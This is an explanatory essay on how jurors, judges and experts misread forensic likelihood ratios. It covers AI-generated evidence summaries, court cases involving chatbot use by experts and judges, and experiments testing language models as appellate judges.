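When a likelihood ratio (LR) is small, expressing it in words instead of numbers can reverse the effect of the evidence. *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence* (Martire, Kemp and colleagues, 2013) reports two experiments with undergraduates and Mechanical Turk recruits. An expert described shoeprint evidence against the defendant using either an LR or the matching phrase from a British verbal scale. According to *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, an article from the National Association of Science Writers, an LR of 4.5 made participants think the defendant slightly more likely to be guilty, as it should. The phrase for the same strength, "weak or limited" support, made them think him less likely to be guilty than they had before hearing the shoeprint evidence.

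Martire and colleagues call this the weak evidence effect. In a follow-up experiment, the share of people whose opinions moved the wrong way depended heavily on the format:

| How the expert expressed the evidence | Share who moved the wrong way |
|---|---|
| Verbal label alone | 64% |
| A mark on a line between the two propositions | 38% |
| Verbal label with the whole scale | 32% |
| Numerical LR | 13% |

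The likely reason is that people expect a prosecution witness to present strong evidence, and they take "weak support" as an admission that the witness has none at all. In the original experiments, the effect did not appear when the weak evidence favoured the defence, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Some of the 13% may also have been online volunteers who weren't paying attention.

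New York's DNA laboratory described likelihood ratios between 1 and 10 as "limited" support, so a juror in one of its cases could have taken evidence against the defendant as evidence for him. That mistake would hurt the prosecution, but the defendant would be hurt if a lawyer or a piece of software replaced the label with "the DNA supports the prosecution."

### When a program agrees with the examiner

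A direct test of machine evidence would give every group of jurors the same conclusion but attribute it to a human examiner for one group, a conventional program for another and an AI system for a third. Rogers and Vanderplas tested part of this comparison. They recruited American adults through the research platform Prolific, and 569 passed the attention checks. Participants read testimony about an attempted robbery in which the only link to the defendant was a bullet that might have come from a gun found in his car.

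The experiment had twelve versions. The firearms examiner reported a match, a mismatch or an inconclusive result. In half the versions, the examiner also presented the result of a matching algorithm, and one of its developers explained how it worked. The algorithm scanned the scratches on each bullet and produced a score between 0 and 1, which was 0.989 for a match, 0.34 for an inconclusive result and 0.034 for a mismatch. Half of the twelve versions included pictures.

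People rated the examiner's credibility, and the reliability and scientific basis of the evidence, very highly in every version, so the scale had almost no room to show any extra trust the algorithm might have added. Rogers and Vanderplas acknowledge this problem and recommend including more information that might make participants doubt the evidence. Their result suggests that people trust an examiner's subjective opinion a great deal even without an algorithm, but it does not show that algorithms have no effect on jurors.

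The algorithm also agreed with the examiner every time, so the experiment can't show which of them jurors would believe if they disagreed. Jurors could misread the score as they could Cybercheck's percentages, because 0.989 is neither a likelihood ratio nor a 98.9% probability that one gun fired both bullets. The examiner in the transcript still told jurors that the bullets were "most likely fired from the same barrel".

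Evidence about AI is even more limited and points towards distrust. In *Hypothetical Courtroom* (2026), a student presentation at the University of Lynchburg, participants read about a defendant with psychopathic traits and an expert who testified about him. They became less confident in the expert after learning that the expert had used AI. This is a small piece of evidence from a psychological case without DNA or fingerprints, and a juror can lose confidence in a witness without giving less weight to the findings. Still, it is a reason not to assume that everyone is impressed by the use of AI.

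### Automation bias before the trial

The better evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, concerns experts. Police search fingerprint databases with software that returns a ranked list of similar prints for an examiner to compare. In the fingerprint case *State v. Lee*, specialists in legal decision-making told New Jersey's Supreme Court that examiners may be more likely to declare a match with a print near the top of the list, even when it is the wrong one (Quigley-McBride, Kukucka and colleagues, 2025, *Brief of Amici Curiae*).

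Searching a large database also makes the examiner's job harder, because the software is good at finding other people's prints that nearly match. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite error rates of 15.9% to 18.1% for such close non-matches, compared with less than 1% in a well-known study of other comparisons. The figures come from different experiments, so the difficulty of the prints may not explain the whole gap.

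Jurors can't easily see this kind of deference. They hear that a program found the defendant and that an experienced examiner then confirmed it, which sounds like two pieces of evidence. If the examiner looked at the program's ranking first, the examiner's opinion may partly repeat the program's result. A laboratory can reduce the problem by hiding the ranking from the examiner or shuffling the list. Quigley-McBride and colleagues add that many people assume algorithms and databases always improve accuracy, so jurors may not think to ask whether the examiner saw the ranking first.

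### Do explanations and instructions help?

In *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025) showed participants a video of an expert who testified about a voice recording and gave a likelihood ratio (LR) of 30 or 3,000. For some participants, the expert also explained what an LR means and how to combine it with the other evidence.

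The explanation made little difference. Morrison and colleagues give the counts after leaving out ambiguous answers from people who began with even odds, for whom Bayes' rule and the transposed conditional lead to the same number:

| | With explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Updated as Bayes' rule requires | 7 of 232 (3.0%) | 2 of 272 (0.7%) |
| Transposed the conditional | 31 of 232 (13%) | 47 of 272 (17%) |

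Thompson and colleagues were not convinced that either difference showed better understanding. They also found that people who thought more highly of the testimony gave it more weight. A participant who understood the likelihood ratio but doubted the expert would therefore have appeared to misunderstand it.

These error rates are much lower than those from experiments that ask people to judge a written statement of the fallacy. In Thompson and Newman's experiment, 86% of participants who had heard an LR accepted at least one fallacious restatement of it as correct, compared with 26% of those who had heard a verbal label. Participants rated their own understanding at 6 out of 7 on average. Many probably agreed with a sentence because it sounded like the testimony. That is less serious than reasoning from the fallacy unprompted, but it still matters in court because lawyers' closing speeches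 contain many such sentences.

Visual aids have had mixed results. Showing people the complete verbal scale cut the weak evidence effect from 64% to 32%. In an older experiment with a 1-in-25 match, a chart that converted prior probabilities into posterior ones did not reduce the rate of transposed conditionals, which was 9% with the chart and 8% without it.

Judges can also instruct jurors on how to weigh evidence. Most of the relevant research concerns eyewitness evidence, for which New Jersey courts adopted detailed jury instructions. Quigley-McBride and colleagues report that these instructions tend to make jurors more sceptical of all eyewitness evidence without helping them tell strong evidence from weak. Suppose 60% of mock jurors convict on strong evidence and 50% on weak evidence. An instruction that lowers those rates to 40% and 30% makes jurors more sceptical but no more discerning.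 A useful instruction would lower the 50% and leave the 60% roughly unchanged.

Instructions that explain their advice have worked better in some studies, but this may not carry over to software. A test of an instruction on machine evidence, such as the one drafted with proposed Rule 707, would need to include both sound and unsound results. An instruction to disregard evidence is even less promising, because jurors struggle to ignore what they have already heard. For that reason, Quigley-McBride and colleagues consider the judge's power to exclude unreliable evidence a stronger safeguard.

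Courts sometimes let an expert testify but insist on more cautious wording. In experiments on firearms testimony, cautious wording had little effect unless the expert said only that he could not exclude the defendant's gun. Samantha Springer, a research assistant at a US centre for forensic statistics, describes a similar result. Verdicts stayed much the same whichever phrase an expert used for a match, and convictions fell slightly when the language was inconclusive.

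Cross-examination did not appear to change verdicts in the firearms experiments either. This casts doubt on one of the reasons the New Jersey judge gave for admitting STRmix's results, which was that a lawyer can question the expert. But the experiments used written summaries, which are a poor substitute for live cross-examination, and a lawyer with specific questions may do better. Caneiro's lawyer, for example, unsettled the laboratory's analyst by running the program in front of her.

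Jurors' existing beliefs about forensic science can make an opposing expert's job harder. Quigley-McBride and colleagues argue that a juror who thinks fingerprint evidence is infallible will tend to discount testimony about its limits. They draw partly on research into opposing forensic psychologists, so it remains uncertain how jurors would respond to an opposing expert who has found a fault in a DNA program.

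### Judges and other professionals

Professional experience helps people interpret the statistics. In one experiment that Morrison and colleagues review, researchers showed people extracts from real trials and asked whether the interpretation was correct. Forensic-medicine students accepted the transposed conditional as correct 69% of the time, forensic-science students 32% and criminal-justice professionals 15%.

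When researchers gave criminal judges and defence lawyers fictitious forensic reports, both groups understood likelihood ratios poorly, mainly because they transposed the conditional. Forensic professionals did much better but still made many mistakes. Like the mock jurors, participants were more confident in their understanding than their answers justified.

These experiments tested how professionals read an expert's statistics, but not whether they would follow a program's advice. A judge who knows that a likelihood ratio is not the probability of guilt may still accept a ratio of a million from software that nobody has tested on a comparable sample. To measure automation bias in judges, researchers would have to give some judges wrong advice from a program and compare their rulings with those of judges who receive no advice.

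### From an online case to a jury room

Rogers and Vanderplas list the main differences between their participants and a real jury. Participants did not go through jury selection or deliberate, they read the testimony in a short written transcript with hardly any other evidence, and a wrong verdict had no consequences. Such experiments can show that a change in wording alters the answers, because participants are randomly assigned to a version, but they are bad at predicting conviction rates. For example, Thompson and Newman's participants convicted on DNA evidence only 24% of the time, but the researchers had given the defendant an alibi and made him or her look little like the attacker.

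Some researchers have tried to make their experiments more like real trials. Springer describes an experiment in which participants listened to a full mock trial, and *Science, Technology, or the Expert Witness* (2016) combined an online experiment with a realistic simulation that used actual jurors or people eligible to serve. Morrison and colleagues want experiments to use simpler cases for now, because details such as an alibi can change how people treat a likelihood ratio (LR) in ways that the researcher can't separate from misunderstanding. They also object that many experiments state an LR about the source of a trace and then ask about guilt, because a participant may accept that the shoe made the print and still think the defendant is innocent.

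Deliberation might correct individual mistakes, but the numbers from the video experiment are not encouraging. If jurors are like the participants who heard no explanation, and a court picks twelve at random, the chance that at least one of them transposes the conditional is:

1 − (1 − 0.17)¹² ≈ 0.89

The chance that at least one juror updates as Bayes' rule requires is about 8%. Most juries would therefore have someone to propose the wrong answer without anyone to work out the right one. Whether the other jurors would accept the wrong answer is unknown, and the defence's fallacy persuaded the students in Thompson and Schumann's study more easily than the prosecution's did.

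"Deference" describes only part of this behaviour. A juror who deferred to a program would adopt its likelihood ratio, and hardly anyone does. People seem to rely mostly on the type of evidence and how credible the witness appears, and only modestly on the number. The word fits better when mock jurors give an examiner the highest rating regardless of the testimony, or when a fingerprint examiner favours the print that the software ranked first.

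Jurors' habit of discounting large numbers also does not protect defendants from a bad tool. Suppose a program reports an LR of a million for worthless evidence, whose true LR is 1. A juror who thinks the defendant is 25% likely to be guilty, and who treats the million as only 10, will end up at 77% when the estimate should have stayed at 25%. By the standard of most of these experiments, that juror has undervalued the evidence.

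## Language models that summarise evidence for police, experts and judges

The experiments on jurors tested figures that an expert presented in court. Long before a trial, police officers, experts and judges may read about the same evidence in a summary that a language model wrote from the case file. A summary can make a finding look stronger or weaker even when the laboratory's number is correct. In several documented cases, nobody could later determine how the model had produced the text.

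### Who uses the assistants

Investigators use language models to work through digital evidence. Cellebrite, known for software that extracts data from phones, sells an assistant called Genesis. Cellebrite's *AI For Investigations* (2026) says users can ask questions about the evidence in a case, that every result can be traced to its source and that the investigator signs off every finding. Its example comes from Bruce Keeble of Interpath, a British financial advisory firm. His team had spent months working out who was involved in suspected wrongdoing around a cancelled share offering, and he says Genesis found the same information in minutes.

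That is good evidence of speed but weak evidence of accuracy. Keeble said the result helped validate his team's findings, but agreement with what investigators already believed proves little by itself, as with Cybercheck. Ali (2026) is more cautious in *Who signs the AI permission slip?*, written for a competitor, Magnet Forensics, saying that AI in digital forensics "has appetite but not trust" and recommending validation and published research.

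Police also use general-purpose chatbots. In October 2026, forces in England and Wales were told to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including preparing court statements, according to *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (Thorne, 2026). The same month, *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (TechSpot, 2026) reported that the police watchdog was investigating a senior Derbyshire detective for alleged gross misconduct.

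Judges are also getting AI tools. Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, announced AI assistants for the Crown Court in June 2026 to reduce record backlogs, according to Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* (2026). Scottish Legal News' *England* lists the uses being trialled as analysing case material, researching the law and identifying cases that are ready for trial. Juries decide guilt in the Crown Court, but the judge rules on what they may hear and sums up the evidence for them. A mistake in a judge's summary could therefore reach jurors who never saw the software.

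These announcements show where people use assistants, but not how often. The instruction to police implies that some officers were already preparing court statements with AI. Counting the known cases would not help much in estimating frequency, because several came to light only through an oversight, such as a judge forgetting to delete a line of chatbot text.

### One laboratory sentence, summarised twice

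The following example is an illustration. A laboratory reports on DNA from the door handle of a burgled house:

*The findings are 1,000 times more probable if Mr A and one unknown person contributed DNA than if two unknown people, unrelated to Mr A, did. The calculation assumes two contributors. It does not address how or when the DNA reached the handle.*

A faithful summary could be shorter without losing anything important:

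*Door handle: LR of 1,000 for Mr A and an unknown person, compared with two unknown people unrelated to him. Assumes two contributors. Does not cover how or when the DNA got there. (Laboratory report, page 3.)*

A distorted one might read:

*DNA strongly links Mr A to the burglary. He is 1,000 times more likely than anyone else to have touched the handle, and the detective's report confirms the match.*

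The distorted version is easier to read, and its only number is the right one. It still contains five errors:

| What the file contains | What the summary has instead | Error |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison with two unknown, unrelated people | "Anyone else" | Drops the second proposition |
| Findings that are 1,000 times more probable | A man who is 1,000 times more likely | Transposes the conditional |
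| An LR that SWGDAM's scale calls "moderate support" | "Strongly links" | Uses a stronger phrase |
| An assumed number of contributors, and no opinion on how the DNA got there | "Touched the handle" | Drops the limitations |
| A detective's report that repeats the laboratory's result | "Confirms the match" | Counts one finding twice |

Without the second proposition, a reader can't tell whom the laboratory compared Mr A with. That matters if he has a brother who could have committed the burglary, because the LR would be far smaller if the laboratory compared Mr A with his brother. Leaving out the assumed number of contributors can mislead as badly, because a different number could change the LR greatly, as it did in the California drug case.

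A summary can also mislead by copying a laboratory's words exactly. New York's old scale and the SWGDAM scale use very different thresholds for "very strong" support. If a model summarises one report on each scale and keeps only the labels, a likelihood ratio of 2,000 looks the same as one of 2 million.

Double counting is easy in a large case file, because people repeat one another. The laboratory's result may appear again in a detective's memo, a charging document and an expert's report. The correct way to combine two findings is:

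combined LR = LR of the first finding × LR of the second, given the first

A memo that only repeats the laboratory's result is equally probable under both propositions once the reader knows that result. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so the combined ratio stays at 1,000. Someone who treats the memo as independent evidence multiplies 1,000 by 1,000 and gets a million. With prior odds of 1 to 10,000, that mistake raises the probability that Mr A contributed DNA from about 9% to 99%.

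A summary can overstate a case even when every sentence in it is accurate, if it includes only the evidence that fits the user's theory. For example, a file might contain ten independent findings, five with a likelihood ratio (LR) of 2 and five with an LR of ½. Together they have an LR of 1 and favour neither side. If a detective asks only for the evidence against the suspect, the summary may include only the five findings with an LR of 2, which have a combined LR of 32.

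A language model may also give a different answer when asked the same question again, because it usually chooses each piece of text partly at random from the likely continuations. One run may produce "moderate support" and the next "strong support". STRmix's results also vary between runs, but the program prints figures that help an expert judge the variation, which a paragraph of prose lacks.

People make all of these mistakes without software, but a fault in a widely used assistant can affect every file it processes, while a detective who misreads a laboratory report affects one case. Automation bias also makes readers less likely to check the original document.

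### What an error rate would have to measure

Nobody can calculate an error rate from the exposed cases, because the total number of summaries they came from is unknown. Links to sources don't provide an error rate either, because they let readers check the statements in a summary but don't point to caveats that the model left out.

A laboratory or court could measure an assistant's errors with test case files, the equivalent of known-source samples. Testers would write files that contain specific limitations, weak findings and repeated results, have the assistant summarise each file several times, and compare the summaries with the files. They would need separate rates for unsupported statements, missing limitations, changes in evidential strength and differences between runs. With a single accuracy score, they could miss a serious error, because a summary with 49 correct sentences and one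 transposed conditional is 98% accurate by sentence count.

Small error rates also add up. If an assistant drops an important limitation from 2% of forensic reports, and a case contains 50 reports, the chance that at least one summary lacks such a limitation is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

If errors are independent, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% would take about 300 test reports without a failure. Testers would have to repeat this work whenever the vendor changed the model. Experiments in which a model decides a case do not measure how well a person decides when relying on the model's account of the evidence.

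### Copilot's three answers in *Matter of Weber*

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a trust dispute in the Surrogate's Court of Saratoga County, New York, a beneficiary complained that his aunt, the trustee, should have sold a house in the Bahamas much earlier. His expert, Charles Ranson, estimated what the proceeds would have earned in an index fund and used Microsoft Copilot to cross-check his calculations. According to the court, Ranson could not recall what he had typed, name the sources Copilot had used or explain how it reached its answer.

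Judge Jonathan Schopf tried Copilot himself, asking it on three court computers what $250,000 invested in the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth at the end of January 2021. It gave a different answer on each computer ($949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000), and none matched Ranson's figure.

The three answers differ by only about 0.3%, as Schopf acknowledged, but he thought any variation cast doubt on Copilot's reliability. A more serious problem is that identical answers could still have been wrong. All three imply growth of about 8.65% a year, which anyone could compare with the fund's published returns. The opinion doesn't mention such a check.

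Schopf also asked Copilot whether it was reliable. It replied "You bet" and added that the user should consult experts on critical matters. He took its answers as a sign that the developers recognised the need for human supervision. The developers may well have recognised it, but a model's description of its own reliability is generated text like the rest of its output.

Schopf decided the case on grounds unrelated to Copilot. He found no breach of duty, and Ranson had started his damages calculation more than three years too early and ignored the $485,000 that the house eventually sold for. But Schopf also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that it should undergo a *Frye* hearing. He contrasted Copilot with DNA software that New York's highest court had accepted in 2022, after a hearing that covered its mathematics and published studies.

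Goldman, in *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, objects to a special rule for AI. An expert who calculates investment returns in a spreadsheet normally has to show it to the other side, so an expert who asks a chatbot should have to show the queries. The principle is sensible, but satisfying it takes more records for a chatbot than for a spreadsheet. A saved spreadsheet contains its formulas and gives the same result each time, whereas running Ranson's prompt again might have produced a fourth answer.

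### The expert who asked for "0% at fault"

The prompts that an expert witness gave an AI tool to write a report survived in a 2026 Texas trial. The trial concerned a 2020 explosion that killed three people at Watson Grinding, a Houston factory. The victims' lawyers blamed 3M partly because it serviced the factory's gas detectors. 3M paid an engineer named Autenrieth $90,000 for a 30-page expert report, according to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026).

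An opposing lawyer noticed a five-page document called a "citation overlay" that looked like chatbot output. Autenrieth's deposition stopped for three hours while he gathered 350 pages of his ChatGPT logs. 404 Media's *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* quotes his request for a report that would "show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion at Watson Grinding". He had also uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked, "what am I looking at?"

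The plaintiffs claimed that ChatGPT had produced more than 80% of the report by 3M's expert, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (2026). 3M tried to disqualify him, but the plaintiffs called him to testify. Irish Legal News' *US* says he admitted that ChatGPT had created most of the report but maintained that he was qualified to give an expert opinion.

The instruction matters more than how much of the text came from ChatGPT, because Autenrieth specified the conclusion before the model wrote the analysis. If the request would have produced a report clearing 3M whether or not the company was at fault, the report's conclusion had a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it was not evidence either way. Experts have always faced pressure to please the people who pay them, but there is rarely such a clear record of how they responded.

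The jury found 3M 30% responsible and awarded the plaintiffs $61.5 million. Two similar verdicts had also held 3M partly responsible, so the result should not be attributed to ChatGPT. The company plans to appeal against all three verdicts.

Other experts have lost credibility because a chatbot invented their references. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) reports that a court excluded the testimony of Professor Hancock, an expert for a state attorney general, and suggested that lawyers may need to ask their experts whether they used AI. Law360's *Bot Errors Doom Expert's Credibility In Tainted-Supplement Suit* reports that in August 2026 a federal judge in Washington state ended a lawsuit over a food supplement after finding that a key expert had destroyed his credibility in the same way.

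False citations are relatively easy to catch, because anyone can look for the article. A missing second proposition leaves no such trace.

Courts have not always excluded testimony from experts who used a chatbot. Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert's Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* describes a lawsuit over an axe whose head came loose. The plaintiff's expert had finished his report before he asked ChatGPT how best to attach a hammer head to its handle, and the court let him testify. ChatGPT's answer could not have shaped his written opinion, but it added little support for it.

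### A filter whose prompts nobody fully recorded

A language model can affect an expert's opinion even when it is used only to select documents. In a lawsuit over a fuel terminal in Connecticut, the Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, hired the historian of science Naomi Oreskes as an expert against Shell. Her research assistant, Alexander Kaurov, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out relevant documents from those Shell had handed over. Oreskes testified that she had used AI "as a sieve", according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026).

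In May 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the foundation to disclose the prompts Shell wanted, which the law firm Dechert believes was the first federal decision of its kind. The foundation objected that the order covered prompts that did not exist, according to E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI*. It had told Shell in 2025 that nobody had stored the experimental prompts.

Judge Vernon Oliver upheld the order in November 2026. He reasoned that prompts which determine what an expert reads are part of the basis for her opinions, so the rules on expert reports require their disclosure. The foundation has until 18 December to comply.

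Oliver's reasoning makes sense because neither side can easily see what a filter missed. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 documents are relevant, and the filter returns 480 documents, including 180 of the relevant ones. The expert can discard the 300 irrelevant documents as she reads, but the other 20 relevant documents are scattered among the 9,520 that the filter rejected. If she checked 500 of those at random, she would have about a one-in-three chance of finding none of the 20. With the prompts, Shell's experts could at least look for a reason the filter would favour documents that support one side.

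### The conviction in Chubut

In June 2025 a judge in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbing a flat. The main evidence was security footage of a man and a car near the building, and an expert's comparison of the footage with the defendant, his clothes and his Renault Clio. Prosecutors said the car in the footage had the same sticker as the Clio and dents in the same places, and that the expert had concluded the man in the footage was the defendant or someone with identical features.

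The defence lawyer argued that the resemblance meant little because much of the local population shared the defendant's Mapuche ancestry. This argument concerns the second proposition, under which the man in the footage is someone else, and how probable the resemblance would be in that case. Three witnesses also placed the defendant at work elsewhere.

In October 2025, an Argentine appeal court, the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, annulled the conviction in *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* and ordered a new trial. The appeal judges had noticed a stray line in the judgment, just above the section that rejected the defence's challenges to the footage and the comparison. In English, it reads, "Here is point IV, re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

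The court did not know which chatbot the judge had used or what he had asked it to do, so it could not trace his reasoning. It concluded that he had probably delegated the decision to the chatbot. He also appeared to have broken the province's rules. The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut's *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025) require human review and the protection of personal data. The appeal judges wrote that they would never have discovered the use of AI without the stray line.

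"Re-edited" could mean that the judge wrote the section and asked the chatbot to tidy it, or that the chatbot had written an earlier draft. The prompts would have shown which happened.

In March 2026, five months after the annulment, the province's highest court reinstated the conviction and sent the defendant's remaining arguments to a new appeal panel. Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut's *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja* holds that an appeal court should review a judge's stated reasons, not the tools the judge used. Under the ruling, breaking the AI rules does not invalidate a judgment unless it violates a constitutional guarantee or causes the parties actual harm. Judges do not have to record which tools they used, because their deliberations are secret.

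This position has some merit. Appeal judges can compare written reasons with the evidence regardless of who drafted them, and nobody expects a judge to keep a transcript of conversations with a clerk. The defence can also point out when a judgment ignores one of its arguments. The approach works less well for evidence that neither side has noticed. If a judge relies on a summary that omits a laboratory's caveat, the judgment may look complete, and the appeal court will have no reason to look for the caveat.

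In a Colombian case, a defence lawyer found a draft conviction in the court's digital file before the parties had finished arguing, according to El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial*. The draft assessed the evidence, imposed 18 years in prison and showed signs of AI use. Colombia's Supreme Court upheld the defendant's rights to due process and an impartial trial. The same draft written without AI would also have suggested that the judge had decided too early. Colombia's Constitutional Court allowed judges to use AI under certain conditions in 2024, as Giammalva Bonfigli explains in *Copiar y pegar*.

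### The case for using assistants

Without a summary, even an imperfect one, often nobody reads the material at all. A phone with 100,000 messages would take about 139 hours to read at five seconds a message. A defence lawyer with ten hours could read 7,200 of them, or about 7%. If one message supports the client's alibi and the lawyer doesn't know where to look, the chance of finding it is also about 7%. A search assistant that missed a fifth of relevant messages would still raise that chance to 80%.

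In this situation, the assistant's mistakes do limited harm because the lawyer reads the original message before using it. A false lead wastes a few seconds, and a missed message leaves the defendant no worse off than before, as long as the lawyer does not treat an empty result as proof that nothing is there. Prosecutors have to be more careful with empty results because they may be required to search for material that helps the defence.

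Assistants could also catch the kinds of problems defence lawyers have found by hand. Phillip Mendoza's lawyer noticed that two Cybercheck reports were identical apart from the date, and software can compare documents quickly. An assistant could check the version of STRmix in a laboratory report against the developers' list of faults, or find every place in a file where the assumed number of contributors changes. A person could confirm each result in minutes.

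The Connecticut case shows why the weaker side may need such tools most. When a large company hands over many documents, an environmental group has to find the few that matter. A rule that made AI-assisted searches too risky would favour the side that could pay more people to read the documents.

### Records that make a summary checkable

The opposing lawyers found plenty to ask about in Autenrieth's logs. Ranson could not remember his prompts, and the judge in Esquel left only one line of his exchange. Courts that demand such records must also require people to keep them, because otherwise they reward people who delete their chats.

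The useful records are small compared with the evidence itself:

| Record | What it lets someone check |
|---|---|
| Every prompt, including abandoned ones and any standing instructions | Whether the user asked for a particular conclusion or tried again until one appeared |
| The product, model version, settings and date | Whether known faults apply, and whether a rerun uses the same system |
| The exact files supplied, with a digital fingerprint of each | Whether the model had the full laboratory report or only an extract |
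| Web pages or passages that the tool retrieved | Where a statement came from, even if the page later changes |
| The complete output before anyone edited it | Which words the model wrote and which caveats a person removed |
| A page reference for each finding | Whether the summary preserves the number, both propositions and the limitations |

An expert who prompts a language model five times and keeps the most helpful answer has selected the result, even if the final prompt looks neutral. Abandoned prompts therefore matter for the same reason as unreported reruns of a DNA program.

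These records can't show why a model omitted a caveat, and asking the model afterwards only produces more text. They also don't guarantee that a rerun will match, especially if the vendor has withdrawn the old version. Someone has to compare the summary with the laboratory's report, which is the most important check and doesn't depend on the model. It is also simpler, since for the DNA on Mr A's door handle it means reading three sentences.

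## Experiments with language models in the judge's role

Researchers have also tested language models that decide the case themselves instead of summarizing evidence for a judge. In most of these experiments, researchers give the model agreed facts and ask it to apply the law. They rarely ask it to judge how much weight a disputed DNA result or bullet comparison deserves.

### A war-crimes appeal

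In 2016 the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn published an experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal, adapted from a real case at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In the appeal, a military chief had supported forces that committed atrocities. The legal question was whether he could be guilty of aiding those crimes if he had not specifically directed his help towards them.

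Some judges read about a remorseful defendant who later worked for reconciliation, while others read about an unrepentant one who ridiculed the tribunal. Each judge also received a precedent that supported either upholding or reversing the conviction. The defendant's character had no obvious legal relevance.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o, running each of the four versions 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences they report. It includes 91 law students from a later round of the original experiment.

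| Defendant | Precedent favours | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Upholding | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Unsympathetic | Upholding | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Sympathetic | Reversing | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Unsympathetic | Reversing | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The defendant's character affected the judges' decisions but made no significant difference to GPT-4o's. Most of the contrast comes from the first row, which seems to represent only about ten judges.

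Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o "applies precedent correctly". This is a generous reading, because the model still upheld the conviction in about three runs out of four when the precedent favoured reversal. Those decisions were not necessarily mistakes, since the precedent was not binding, but Posner and Saran acknowledge a possible bias towards upholding convictions. Still, changing the precedent shifted the rate at which GPT-4o upheld the conviction by 22 percentage points, compared with 32 for the students.

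None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written explanations, although it had evidently influenced them. This is a problem for the Argentine ruling that appeal courts should review a judge's stated reasons and not the tools behind them, because stated reasons can leave out what drove a decision, whether a person or a model wrote them.

The results also changed with the instructions. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, sympathy still had no significant effect, but the effect of precedent disappeared. When they asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, it agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, the opposite of the judges' pattern.

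GPT-4o is now well out of date. Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with six other models, up to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which newer versions have also replaced. Most still resembled the students more than the judges, but sympathy affected some of them. GPT-4.1 followed precedent at one randomness setting and went against it at another.

Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed subtle cues about the defendant because it worked from summaries of the longest documents, while several newer models read the full text. Their description of the method makes this explanation unlikely, because the cues were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word.

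They also argue that GPT-4o is probably the worse judge because it decided like a student. That follows only if professional experience improved these particular decisions, which an experiment without an agreed right answer can't show.

### How far a better advocate can sway the result

A judge should respond to good arguments without simply favouring whoever has the better lawyer. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured this in language models using 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote short arguments for each side, and 20 model configurations then decided between the arguments in randomly chosen pairs.

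Each advocate model was equally likely to argue either side. If the quality of the arguments made no difference, each should have won about half its contests. Suttle and Lillis measured the departure from that:

persuadability = |wins for A − wins for B| / (2 × number of contests)

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 contests, the score is (75 − 25) / 200, or 0.25, out of a maximum of 0.5. Scores averaged over all pairs of advocates ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate won about 58% to 70% of the time.

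The table gives figures for 12 of the 20 configurations. The first column of results shows how often the better advocate won in the most uneven pairing. The next shows how often the decision changed when the researchers reversed the order of the two arguments. The last column is from a test in which each model decided the case without any arguments and then, in a fresh prompt, received one argument for the opposite conclusion.

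| Model acting as judge | Reasoning setting | Better advocate won | Changed with order | Changed after one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (large) | Higher | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| | Lower | 79% | 16% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (large) | Higher | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| | Lower | 66% | 11% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 (large) | Higher | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| | Lower | 73% | 14% | 19% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 (large) | On | 87% | 24% | 74% |
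| | Off | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (small) | On | 82% | 22% | 44% |
| | Off | 76% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-5-nano (small) | Higher | 72% | 31% | 70% |
| | Lower | 63% | 58% | 82% |

(For Gemini, the last two columns come from version 3.1, because Google had withdrawn version 3 by then.)

More reasoning did not reliably make models harder to persuade. It usually lowered the persuadability score slightly for the large commercial models and often raised it for small ones, but only one of these differences was statistically significant. The difference between large and small models was clearer when they were given only one side's argument. The large commercial models seldom changed their decisions, while most of the small ones usually did.

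A low persuadability score can reflect inconsistent decisions rather than independent judgment. With GPT-5-nano at its lower setting, the better advocate won only 63% of the time, but the decision changed in 58% of trials when the arguments swapped places, about as often as if the model had chosen at random.

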